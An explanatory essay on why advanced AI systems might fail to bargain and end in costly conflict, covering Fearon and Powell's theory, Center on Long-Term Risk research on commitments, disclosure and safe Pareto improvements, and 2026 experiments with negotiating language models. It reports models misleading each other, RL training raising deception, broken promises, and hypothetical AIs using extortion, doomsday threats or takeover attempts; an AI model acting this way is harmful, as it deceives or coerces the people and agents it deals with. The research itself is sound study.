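# Why advanced AI systems might fail to bargain and end up in catastrophic conflict

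## Why is conflict between rational agents a puzzle?

A bargaining failure happens when the parties to a dispute fail to reach a settlement that all of them would have preferred to what they got. War is the standard example, and long strikes and ruinous lawsuits are others. Economists and political scientists have studied such failures among people, firms and states for decades. Since about 2019, a small group of researchers have asked whether advanced AI systems could fail in the same way, and they worry that the losses would grow with the parties' capabilities. Most of them have been at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale.

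Conflict between capable agents is puzzling because a deal can leave both better off than they could expect to be after a fight. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 points. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 points and B the rest. For instance, a 60–40 split gives each side 10 points more than it expects from fighting.

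The set of deals that every party prefers to fighting is the *bargaining range*. Here it is 20 points wide, because fighting would destroy 20 points of value that a deal lets the two sides share. A fight would therefore be a *costly conflict*, an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. This is true even for the winner. If A fights and wins, A ends with 90 and B with −10, but if B had handed over the prize without a fight, A would have ended with 100 and B with 0.

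"Bargaining" has a broad meaning in this literature. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni follows the economist Thomas Schelling and uses the word for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. His examples include dividing computing power among stakeholders, diplomacy between national projects to build general AI, and negotiations over norms for settling space. The important features are each party's demands and what it will do if those demands clash, whether or not anyone haggles over a price.

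### From three explanations to two

The political scientist James Fearon gave the argument its general form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He scaled the prize to 1 and wrote *p* for A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the two sides' costs of fighting. If both sides are risk-neutral, they both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to fighting. The costs are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have a wide range of such deals even if a war would do them little damage. Risk aversion widens the range further. If both sides are averse enough to risk, they would prefer some deals even to a fight with no costs.

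The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and rational parties know that it exists even when their estimates of it differ. Second, neither party would prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. Third, the prize can be divided in any proportion.

Fearon criticized a set of familiar explanations for war because they ignore the bargaining range. One is that states fight when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Suppose A holds only 40 of the 100 points today. It expects 50 from a fight, so it gains by attacking, and many accounts would stop there. But B expects only 30 from that fight and would much rather concede 11 points, which would leave A with 51 and B with 49. Another explanation is anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that could keep the peace. Anarchy explains why states are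 free to fight, but not why they don't settle first when both can foresee what they would lose by fighting.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) calls this the "inefficiency puzzle of war". In Powell's version, B knows exactly what A expects to get from fighting, here 50 points, so B can offer A that much and keep the other 50. If they fought, B would get only 30, because the two sides would lose 20 points by fighting. As long as fighting loses something, B always does better by conceding what A expects to get from it, however large the concession.

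Fearon proposed three answers that do address the puzzle:

- **Private information.** One party knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to misrepresent it in order to get a better deal.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal exists that both prefer to war, but at least one party would later have a reason to break it, and the other knows this.
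- **Indivisible stakes.** The prize allows only a few possible divisions, and none of them falls inside the bargaining range.

The middle item concerns *credible commitments*, which are promises or threats that others can see will be carried out, even when doing so no longer benefits whoever made them. States find such commitments hard to make because no court can enforce them.

Fearon himself doubted the last explanation, that some issues cannot be divided. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would sit on the Spanish throne. Even a throne can be bargained over in principle, since the candidates could have taken turns or one side could have paid the other, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska. Fearon suspected that when leaders cannot split an issue, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

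Powell went further and rejected indivisibility as a separate explanation. A lottery that gives each side the same odds as a war, but without the costs, is better for both, so the only obstacle is that the loser might not honour the result, which is a commitment problem. That left two explanations. Powell favoured commitment problems, but he warned that the term explains little if it is just a label for whatever goes wrong when nobody enforces agreements.

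In a footnote, Powell also mentioned another possible explanation, which Fearon had suggested to him privately. Some situations have several stable outcomes, some peaceful and some not, and the parties might end up in a bad one. Powell thought this explanation was weak without a theory of why rational parties would pick the worse outcome. A different version of the idea appeared sixteen years later.

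### What machines might change

Jesse Clifton applied this theory to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for CLR that appeared in parts from December 2019. "Transformative" AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton considered both powerful agents with their own goals and people who rely on narrower but powerful tools, since either could end up in a destructive conflict.

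The agenda begins with textbook games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Clifton's version, both lose 1 point if both cooperate and 2 points if both defect; a lone defector loses nothing, while the lone cooperator loses 3. Whatever the other player does, a player loses fewer points by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others. Yet both players would do better if both cooperated, so a bad outcome can be stable even when nobody makes a mistake. A binding contract to cooperate would solve the problem, which is why the ability to commit matters so much in what follows.

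Clifton kept private information and commitment problems from Fearon's list. He dropped indivisible stakes for the reason Powell gave, which he adapted to machines by noting that two parties who trust the same war simulator could use a simulated war to decide who gets the prize.

Clifton expected machines to differ from people in three ways. They might make credible commitments that people cannot, modify themselves or build successors with different goals or fixed instructions, and model one another far better than human negotiators can, perhaps by reading each other's code. These abilities could help prevent conflict, since Fearon's two surviving explanations both describe things that parties cannot show or cannot promise. But a party that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a threat, and Clifton listed among the possible downsides of his own research programme that a better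 understanding of commitment might make extortion more effective. He also doubted that expected-utility theory would always fit. Systems with humans in the loop, or systems produced by evolution-like training, might rely on a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures well.

### The 2022 list

The fullest version of the list is in a 2022 sequence of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. In one of these posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict*, Clifton asked what could lead artificial general intelligences (AGIs) into costly conflict if each maximises expected utility. His answer was private information that the parties do not disclose, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and *miscoordination*, a failure to settle on the same deal although peaceful deals are available and enforceable. He claimed that this list is exhaustive apart from "a few implausible edge cases".

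The argument for that claim is informal and works by elimination. It concerns games in which every equilibrium is inefficient, so that even players who correctly foresee each other's strategies end up with a costly outcome. For the case where nobody has private information, Clifton relied on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. Players who can make these commitments and can also randomise jointly can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if no efficient equilibrium exists, the players must be unable to commit in this way or unable to randomise over something they cannot divide. Private information is another possible cause, provided the players cannot or will not disclose what they know.

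That leaves games in which a good equilibrium exists but the players miss it. They might settle into a bad equilibrium instead. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if they both hunt a stag and 1 each if they both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so if each expects the other to hunt hares, both do, and neither has a reason to change. Clifton thought this unlikely among highly capable agents, though his definition of rationality does not rule it out.

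The players might also not be in equilibrium. An agent can maximise expected utility given its own beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong about what the other side will do. Two agents can therefore both hope for peace, make reasonable guesses about each other's demands, and still end up in a fight, which is called miscoordination. In a last, odder case, an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its counterpart punishes cooperators and spares defectors.

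Powell's objection to Fearon's private suggestion does not apply to miscoordination in this sense. Powell asked why rational parties would choose a worse equilibrium over a better one. On the 2022 account, they need not choose any equilibrium, because neither knows the other's strategy when it has to act.

The argument seems sound as a way of sorting cases, but its list is complete partly because "miscoordination" is such a broad category. It covers every case where both sides leave some room for peace and bet wrongly, so Powell's warning about catch-all labels applies to it as much as to "commitment problem". Knowing that a conflict must fall under one of the headings doesn't help us estimate how often any of them will occur. The list also leaves out the agents that worried Clifton in 2020, whose behaviour does not fit a utility function.

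The puzzle also arises only when fighting is costly for everyone involved. An agent that wanted only to harm its rival would not see fighting as a loss, so there would be no puzzle. Clifton considered such pure cases unlikely. Milder *conflict-prone preferences*, such as some spite or a taste for risk, matter more because they narrow the bargaining range, which makes it easier for the other causes of conflict to prevent a deal. In the 100-point example, suppose B values every point that A loses as half a point for itself. B will then accept deals that give A at most about 63 points, down from 70. This removes a third of the range, though the odds and material costs of fighting haven't changed.

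### Where suffering comes in

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is interested in conflict between AI systems because it is concerned about *s-risks*, or suffering risks. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by Althaus and Gloor, gives the usual definition: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to the future suffering that we should expect and that our actions could affect. An s-risk differs from an existential risk, which threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In Althaus and Gloor's example, an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones is an s-risk, even though humanity has survived and most lives in that future go well.

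DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) sorts s-risks into three kinds: incidental, where suffering is a side effect of some other aim; agential, where an intelligent being causes it on purpose; and natural, where no agent causes it. It lists conflict between AI systems under agential risks, as one of several reasons an AI might create suffering deliberately. Systems that fail to reach a compromise might inflict suffering as a tactic, even if none of them wants it for its own sake.

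The guide describes this route in one paragraph and returns to it among the remedies, which include closer coordination between AI laboratories and research on bargaining methods that would keep AI systems out of conflict. DiGiovanni cited Fearon and the 2022 sequence for the causes of conflict, and said their explanations apply to superhuman AIs to the extent that those AIs behave as game-theoretically rational actors. The guide's claim about AI conflict therefore depends on how well the older theory holds for machines.

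DiGiovanni's work has since concentrated on commitment. His 2026 model of bargaining leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is fully credible, but it does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, CLR's current agenda from April 2026, he treats credible commitments as something that creates new opportunities for AIs to cooperate but could also cause conflict, since two parties could each lock in demands that the other will not meet.

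## Would AI systems that can inspect each other still fight?

In the 100-point example, A and B each knew how much fighting would hurt the other, and each could rely on any deal they made. Real adversaries often don't know this or can't rely on a deal, and either problem can turn a dispute into a fight. Advanced AI systems might solve both problems by letting each other examine how they work. Whether they would still fight depends on how much they could prove this way and whether they would have reason to prove it.

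### Hidden costs and risky offers

Suppose A still wins a fight with probability 0.6 and loses 10 points by fighting, but does not know how much B would lose. A strong B would lose 10 points, so it expects 30 from a fight. A weak B would lose 30 points, so it expects only 10. A makes one final offer, and if B rejects it, they fight.

If A offers 30 points, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 70. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights and A's expected payoff falls to 50. When the chance that B is strong is 0.25, A's expected payoff from the low offer is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 points. This is more than the certain 70, so A makes the low offer, and war follows one time in four. A would make the low offer whenever it thought B was less likely to be strong than weak.

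Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A has made no error, even when the gamble ends in war. B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. A weak B would gain 20 points if A believed the same announcement, so A learns nothing from it.

Powell doubted that hidden information could explain long wars, because fighting tends to reveal what each side was hiding. He cited Fearon's observation that after a few years, both sides of an insurgency usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In 1939, as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims, it became surer that it would rather fight than satisfy them. Such cases are part of the reason Powell favoured commitment problems as an explanation for war.

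### Deals that will not last

Now suppose both sides know everything, but A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and either side can reopen a deal after the change. A expects 50 points if it fights immediately. If it waits, B will expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 points from a fight and will leave A at most 30. B could promise A 55 points permanently, and both would prefer this to an immediate fight, since B would keep 45 points instead of the 30 it expects from fighting. But A knows B would break the promise once B was stronger, so A attacks while it still has the advantage.

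A small shift would not force A to attack. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B would later concede up to 60 points, so A could wait. With these numbers, A has to attack only if its chance falls by more than 20 percentage points, the same number of points that a fight would destroy. Powell found the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars and surprise attacks where striking first brings an advantage. It also applies when the disputed thing is a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967, because whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next round of bargaining.

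The lottery that Powell proposed for indivisible stakes has the same problem. If A has a 60% chance of winning the draw, A expects 60 points and B expects 40, each 10 more than from a fight. But if B wins, A gets nothing and could still expect 50 points from a war, so something must bind the loser to honour the result. The simulated war that Clifton proposed for AI systems also needs something to bind the loser.

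In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same two causes to war between humans and AI. He argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and could grow in sudden jumps.

### What inspection could fix

Suppose B can prove how much a fight would harm it. A would then gain by offering a strong B 30 points, since that leaves A with 70 and a war would leave it with 50. If A shares even a little of that gain, a strong B has a reason to supply the proof, and A can infer that a B that stays silent is weak. With many levels of strength, the strongest disclose first, then the strongest of those who remain, until A can infer that any B still silent is among the weakest. Economists call this *unraveling*. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published versions of the argument in 1981. It implies that the possibility of proof is sometimes enough to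 reveal how strong every B is.

AI systems might be far better than states at providing such proof. Clifton suggested that AGIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until they understood which commitments were in place. Two AGIs could make a treaty binding through a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to act on the treaty. In the power-shift example, B could hand control to a successor that would keep giving A its 55 points however strong it became.

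However, unraveling can fail if disclosure takes resources, if A cannot tell whether B is able to disclose, or if the proof would also reveal something else. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates the last case with two countries on the brink of war. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and the country has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. The first country would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors assessing the army would also discover the vulnerable spot. A strong second country may therefore refuse inspection, and war can follow even though it could have proved its strength.

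The paper's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each player commits to a rule that takes the other player's rule as input. If the other rule is the agreed one, the player discloses its information and carries out the deal. Otherwise, it withholds its information and punishes the other side. The second country could then disclose its information only to a rival whose rule forbids a sneak attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with these abilities always have an efficient equilibrium. More exactly, an outcome can be an equilibrium if the players can jointly bring it about and it gives each of them at least what it could expect when the others punish it and keep their own information private. Bargainers who cannot prove what they know have no such guarantee. A 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that a buyer and a seller with private valuations cannot, in general,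 be sure of completing every worthwhile trade if each must have an incentive to report its valuation honestly. With verified disclosure, players need no such incentive because they can only disclose the truth.

Conditional rules can also get stuck in a loop, because each depends on whether the other side cooperates. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted a method that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other does, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without checking, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A program that cheats can sometimes exploit this unchecked cooperation, but it can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that limit is about 2% of *u*.

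The theorem rests on strong assumptions. No player can fake a disclosure, and every player can bind itself to a rule that depends on the others' rules. The players also begin with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and they share a source of randomness they all trust. Even if an efficient equilibrium exists, the players may not reach it, because there may be many such equilibria, each dividing the gains differently.

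In practice, an agent must also show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour, and sharing the code may expose secrets it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested letting copies of the agents read each other in a sealed box that would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out forbidden information. They acknowledged that today's AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires. They were also unsure whether neural networks trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated.

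### Why inspection might come too late

Clifton gave three reasons why AGIs might still fight over hidden information or broken promises. One is competitive pressure while several AI systems are gaining power at once. Opaque systems might know how to build transparent successors, but if the work is slow and difficult, whichever system stops to do it could fall decisively behind. Another is that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or understand an opponent's inner workings, which would leave them little better than humans at avoiding one.

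Power would probably shift fastest during a period of rapid progress, so commitment problems could be worst when the tools for solving them were least developed. Waiting for better tools would not solve the problem if a rival expects to be much weaker by the time they arrive.

Clifton's remaining reason, the limits of computation, could apply even to mature systems. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may have no short description, so a rival could learn it only by running simulations, which need a lot of computation, of what that civilisation would do in many situations. The rival might also be unable to check that the information it had seen was real. This objection is more speculative, and it concerns complete disclosure, whereas a rough but reliable estimate of the other side's strength might be enough for many deals.

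Partial progress could also make matters worse. Clifton was unsure whether work on commitment and disclosure would reduce the losses from conflict overall, because more credible commitments might encourage actors to make more threats, and the extra losses could outweigh the benefits. Suppose A can bind itself to harm B unless B hands over 20 points, and that A would lose 10 points by carrying out the threat. B gives in only if it can verify that the threat is binding. If B can verify this 20% of the time, A expects to lose 4 points by making the threat (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10), so it doesn't make it. At 50%, A expects to gain 5 points, so it makes the threat and carries it out half the time. At 100%, B always gives in and A never harms B. In this example, the most harm occurs at an intermediate level of credibility, which is where AI systems would probably be for some time.

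### Tests with current models

Experiments with language models can show whether the models mislead each other, keep their promises and make good use of information, but not how often advanced AI systems would go to war. In the tests so far, the stakes are simulated goods or points, and no agent can attack another or inspect its code.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so some price would benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, and earned nothing if it never did. In some trials, both agents knew both limits. In others, one or both knew only the range containing the other's limit. Each of five models, including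 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained against itself 320 times.

At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition, although the agents were often misleading. Another model graded their honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one agent knew both limits, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. The better-informed agent still got the smaller share of the gain with all five models, although theory predicts that it will take most of it. For example, when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits, it received 29% of the available gain and the buyer received 70%. This is a reason to be cautious about applying models of rational bargaining to systems like these.

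The results changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for its own share of the gain and added no reward for deception. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of that gain, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72.

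After the model learned both roles by bargaining against itself, it closed fewer deals. In some conditions, it lost as much as 14% of the available gain. Any deal in this game captures the whole gain, so this means about 14 more failures in every 100 negotiations. The messages remained polite and bland, but the offers went beyond what the other side could accept. Similarly, DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people.

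These findings fit the first explanation for war, because agents under pressure to get more for themselves misled each other more and sometimes lost the deal. But the study trained one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents lost only the gain from trade when a sale failed. Agents that faced a ruinous war might bargain more cautiously. The agents also could not prove their limits to each other, so the study could not test whether verified disclosure would have prevented the failed deals.

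*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. Each player starts with two green chips. The rest of one player's chips are red and the rest of the other's are blue, so on many boards at least one player needs help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's later steps, but in the basic game nothing makes them keep the promise. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against themselves on 80 boards.

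Without contracts, players failed to honour 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These failures include cases where a player had run out of the right chips. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, software carried out the agreed chip transfers automatically, and the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61% without a contract.

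Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contracts on those boards, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. A judge model enforced them by rereading the negotiation at every turn. The players seemed to rely too heavily on these contracts and made fewer of the additional trades they needed. Binding agreements can therefore help even fairly weak models, but the form of the agreement matters. Because CT-Bench supplied the enforcement, much as a court would, it shows what agents might do with binding contracts but not whether rival AI systems could create them without an outside enforcer.

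Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, came closer to testing disclosure itself by varying how much ten newer models knew about the other side. In one setting, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement 70% of the time when the agents knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and 93% of the time when they knew each other's exact values. With six messages, Grok 4.7's rate rose from 80% to 100%. The private-information account predicts these increases, although in both cases the gains from trade became much less evenly divided.

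The same openness led to worse results in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named a single price simultaneously. When the agents knew everyone's exact values, rather than just their ranking, every model's sellers asked for more and nearly every model's buyers offered less. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%, and Grok 4.7 realised 62%, down from 97%. Even though the agents knew each other's values, they missed profitable trades because each side tried to claim more of the gain without knowing what the other would demand.

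## Why might AI systems that can bind themselves still make clashing demands?

Suppose A and B know everything about each other's strength and costs, and each can make any promise or threat binding. They are equally strong and have 100 points to divide. If they fight, each gets 30. Each must lock in a demand of 40 or 60 points before seeing the other's demand, and they split any points left over equally. In the table, A's points come first.

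| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

Demanding 60 rather than 40 gains A 10 points if B demands 40 and loses A 10 points if B demands 60. A therefore does better on average by demanding 60 whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to demand 40. If each agent thinks this about the other, both demand 60 and each gets 30, although they could have had 50 each. They have made *incompatible commitments*, which are binding demands that add up to more than there is to divide. Neither agent lied or broke a promise, and each chose the best demand given its beliefs.

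The table has the structure of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will win, provided the other driver sees it in time and hasn't done the same. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger this creates for AI systems as "commitment races". If the first agent to commit wins the concession, every agent has a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking carefully about the commitment.

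The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

A more destructive fight makes the gamble less attractive. If fighting left each agent with nothing, A would have to be more than 80% confident that B would demand 40 for the gamble to be worthwhile. But B would also have more to lose from a fight, which gives A reason to be more confident that B would demand 40.

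### Three ways to avoid a clash

Conditional commitments solve some problems of this kind. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same commitment. This works because both players want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A and B, by contrast, disagree about whether a 60–40 or a 40–60 split is better, and both splits use up the whole prize.

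In DiGiovanni's 2026 model of bargaining, each agent commits to a *program*, a bargaining procedure that can respond to the other agent's procedure. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise demand at least half. Bargaining starts once each agent knows the other's program. Before then, an agent can commit to part of a program, take time to think, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. It might close a channel to show that the other agent cannot influence it by making an early demand.

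DiGiovanni's central question in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) is why agents with these abilities would not always make compatible demands. He considers three ways they might try to guarantee compatibility.

B could read A's program, perhaps on a server that both agents trust, before choosing its own. But A's program can include a clause that raises A's demand if B looked first. A has reason to include it because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt, and an agent that adapts will probably concede. If A cannot write such a clause, it can monitor the server and lock in a high demand as soon as B looks.

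Suppose B expects A to demand 60 if B looks, so looking gets B 40 points. Demanding 40 without looking would get B at least as much, and 50 if A also demanded 40. So B has no reason to look, and it faces the original gamble again.

B could instead use a program that demands 60 but drops to 40 if the demands clash. If A's demand were fixed, this program would never do worse than a rigid demand for 60. But A's program can demand 60 from any program that backs down and accept 40 from any that doesn't. If B expects this, it will prefer the rigid demand, because that would get B 60 points rather than 40. But if A has also made a rigid demand for the same reason, they fight.

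*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two AI assistants that are scheduling a meeting. Each assistant's principal has a favourite time slot, worth 3 points to that principal and 1 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 point to each, and both get 0 if they don't meet. Each assistant thinks the other is probably using a flexible program, which insists on its principal's favourite slot but gives way to a stubborn program, one that never gives way itself. This belief is plausible, because a flexible program wins against weak opponents and avoids clashing with stubborn ones. But the best response to a flexible program is a stubborn one, so both assistants submit stubborn programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

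Waiting and backing down fail for the same reason: when an agent is willing to accommodate, the other side can gain by demanding more.

The agents might also coordinate without observing each other. Under *acausal* decision theories, an agent can treat its own choice as settling what a sufficiently similar agent will choose, even if neither can affect the other. If A and B both reason this way, each might conclude that if it demands 40, the other will too, and both will get 50.

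DiGiovanni replies that this would require the agents to share the whole process that turns their evidence into a choice of program, not only a decision theory. Two agents with the same theory might model the problem differently, notice different facts about each other, or use different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. They might also have different evidence when they commit. His earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that there is no strong reason to expect AGIs to become similar enough for this. The reply is weaker for copies of a single model, which might share almost everything except their evidence, than for systems that rival developers trained separately.

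### Would rational agents predict each other?

An obvious objection is that highly capable agents should be good at predicting each other. If A and B each knew the other would demand 60, either would do better by demanding 40. Standard game theory therefore predicts that rational players reach a Nash equilibrium.

DiGiovanni thinks this is a very strong assumption when agents can choose from a huge range of conditional programs. He also points out that agents have a reason to remain uncertain, because one that learns enough to predict its opponent might end up in an equilibrium that favours the opponent, as B does when it reads A's program and settles for 40. He knows of no standard justification for Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

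DiGiovanni considers several defences of the prediction. One is that agents can learn from each other's past behaviour, and a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proves that rational learning can lead to Nash equilibrium. He answers that the past may be a poor guide for A in this kind of dispute. B's earlier decisions depended on its beliefs about other agents, which it has probably revised since. The earlier disputes might also have had much lower stakes, or an authority that could enforce the rules.

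Another defence is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place. This works only if only one choice is rational, an assumption the economist David Pearce criticised in 1984. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that rational agents form several clusters, each with its own style of reasoning. An agent's own reasoning would then help it predict others in its cluster, but not those outside it.

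DiGiovanni also thinks the evidence on how real agents behave counts against equilibrium models rather than for them, since people often depart from these models even in simple games. Fully informed language models missed profitable trades in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, which is at least consistent with his view.

DiGiovanni proposes studying what each agent might plausibly believe, instead of assuming that the agents are in equilibrium. He takes this approach from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that other agents' acts are, like natural disasters, just facts about an uncertain world. On this view, an agent forms beliefs about what others will do and chooses accordingly.

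Even reaching an equilibrium would not guarantee peace. In one equilibrium of the 40–60 game, each agent chooses its demand by tossing a fair coin. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, yet they fight one time in four.

DiGiovanni's replies show that capable agents could misjudge each other, but not that they would do so in the way that leads to a fight. In the 40–60 game, that requires both agents to be too confident that the other will settle for less. Unsure agents could choose moderate demands, which are compatible with a wider range of opponents. DiGiovanni rejects the claim that clashing demands are inevitable, and in his 2023 post he expected smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict. He objects to others' confidence that they will always avoid it.

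### Making a clash less destructive

Agents that cannot guarantee compatible demands might still be able to limit the damage when their demands clash. The main proposal is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

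*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced SPIs for people who let representatives play a game for them. The people trust their representatives' skill but don't know how they will play. By default, each person would tell their representative to do as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the people could jointly give different instructions that were certain to leave no one worse off than the default. For example, they might rule out some actions or tell the representatives to value the outcomes differently.

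In the SPIs that CLR emphasises, the agents keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. They might accept the result of a simulated war, or of a lottery with the same odds, while bargaining as if the war would be real. Suppose A and B find a way to fight that leaves each with 35 points rather than 30. Each then loses less if their demands clash, and nothing changes if they don't. They can agree to this without settling what a fair division of the 100 points would be, which is the question that caused the clash.

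The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of an AI successor. A demands that its own values make up 50% of the successor's. B demands 80% for its values and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so programs that commit the agents to them with no fallback lead to disaster. The agents could instead use *renegotiation programs*, which make the same demands but propose that, if the demands clash, both sides attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They would still fight, but less destructively.

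A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. When that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the original outcome.

This design is meant to avoid the weakness of a program that simply backs down. Renegotiation changes B's behaviour only if A makes the same demands it would have made against B's original program. If A demands more because B is willing to renegotiate, A cannot get the better outcome.

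### What the theory guarantees

Even if an SPI would benefit everyone, each agent must also prefer to adopt it, given its beliefs about the others. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when agents that maximise expected utility, but may have mistaken beliefs about each other, would prefer to adopt an SPI.

In one proposed solution, each program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of a clash, and it can adjust this list depending on the other program. If the lists overlap, the agents choose an outcome from the overlap that wastes none of the available gains. The agents therefore don't have to propose exactly the same improvement.

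DiGiovanni and colleagues then define a floor for each agent, the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. Under their assumptions, A loses nothing by adding outcomes to its list that raise B to B's floor but no higher. If A offered more, B would have a reason to remove A's favourite outcomes from its own list and hold out for the better offer. When both agents extend their lists this way, each is sure to receive at least its floor, so neither does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other.

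In the 40–60 game, an agent that concedes gets 40 points, so the floor is 40 rather than the 30 each agent would get from fighting. But if each agent could demand all 100 points, conceding fully would leave an agent with 0, and the theorem would guarantee it no more than the 30 it gets from fighting. The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse than surrender, as it would be if B triggered its doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that agents with certain beliefs have no incentive to go beyond the floor, so a stronger general guarantee would need further assumptions.

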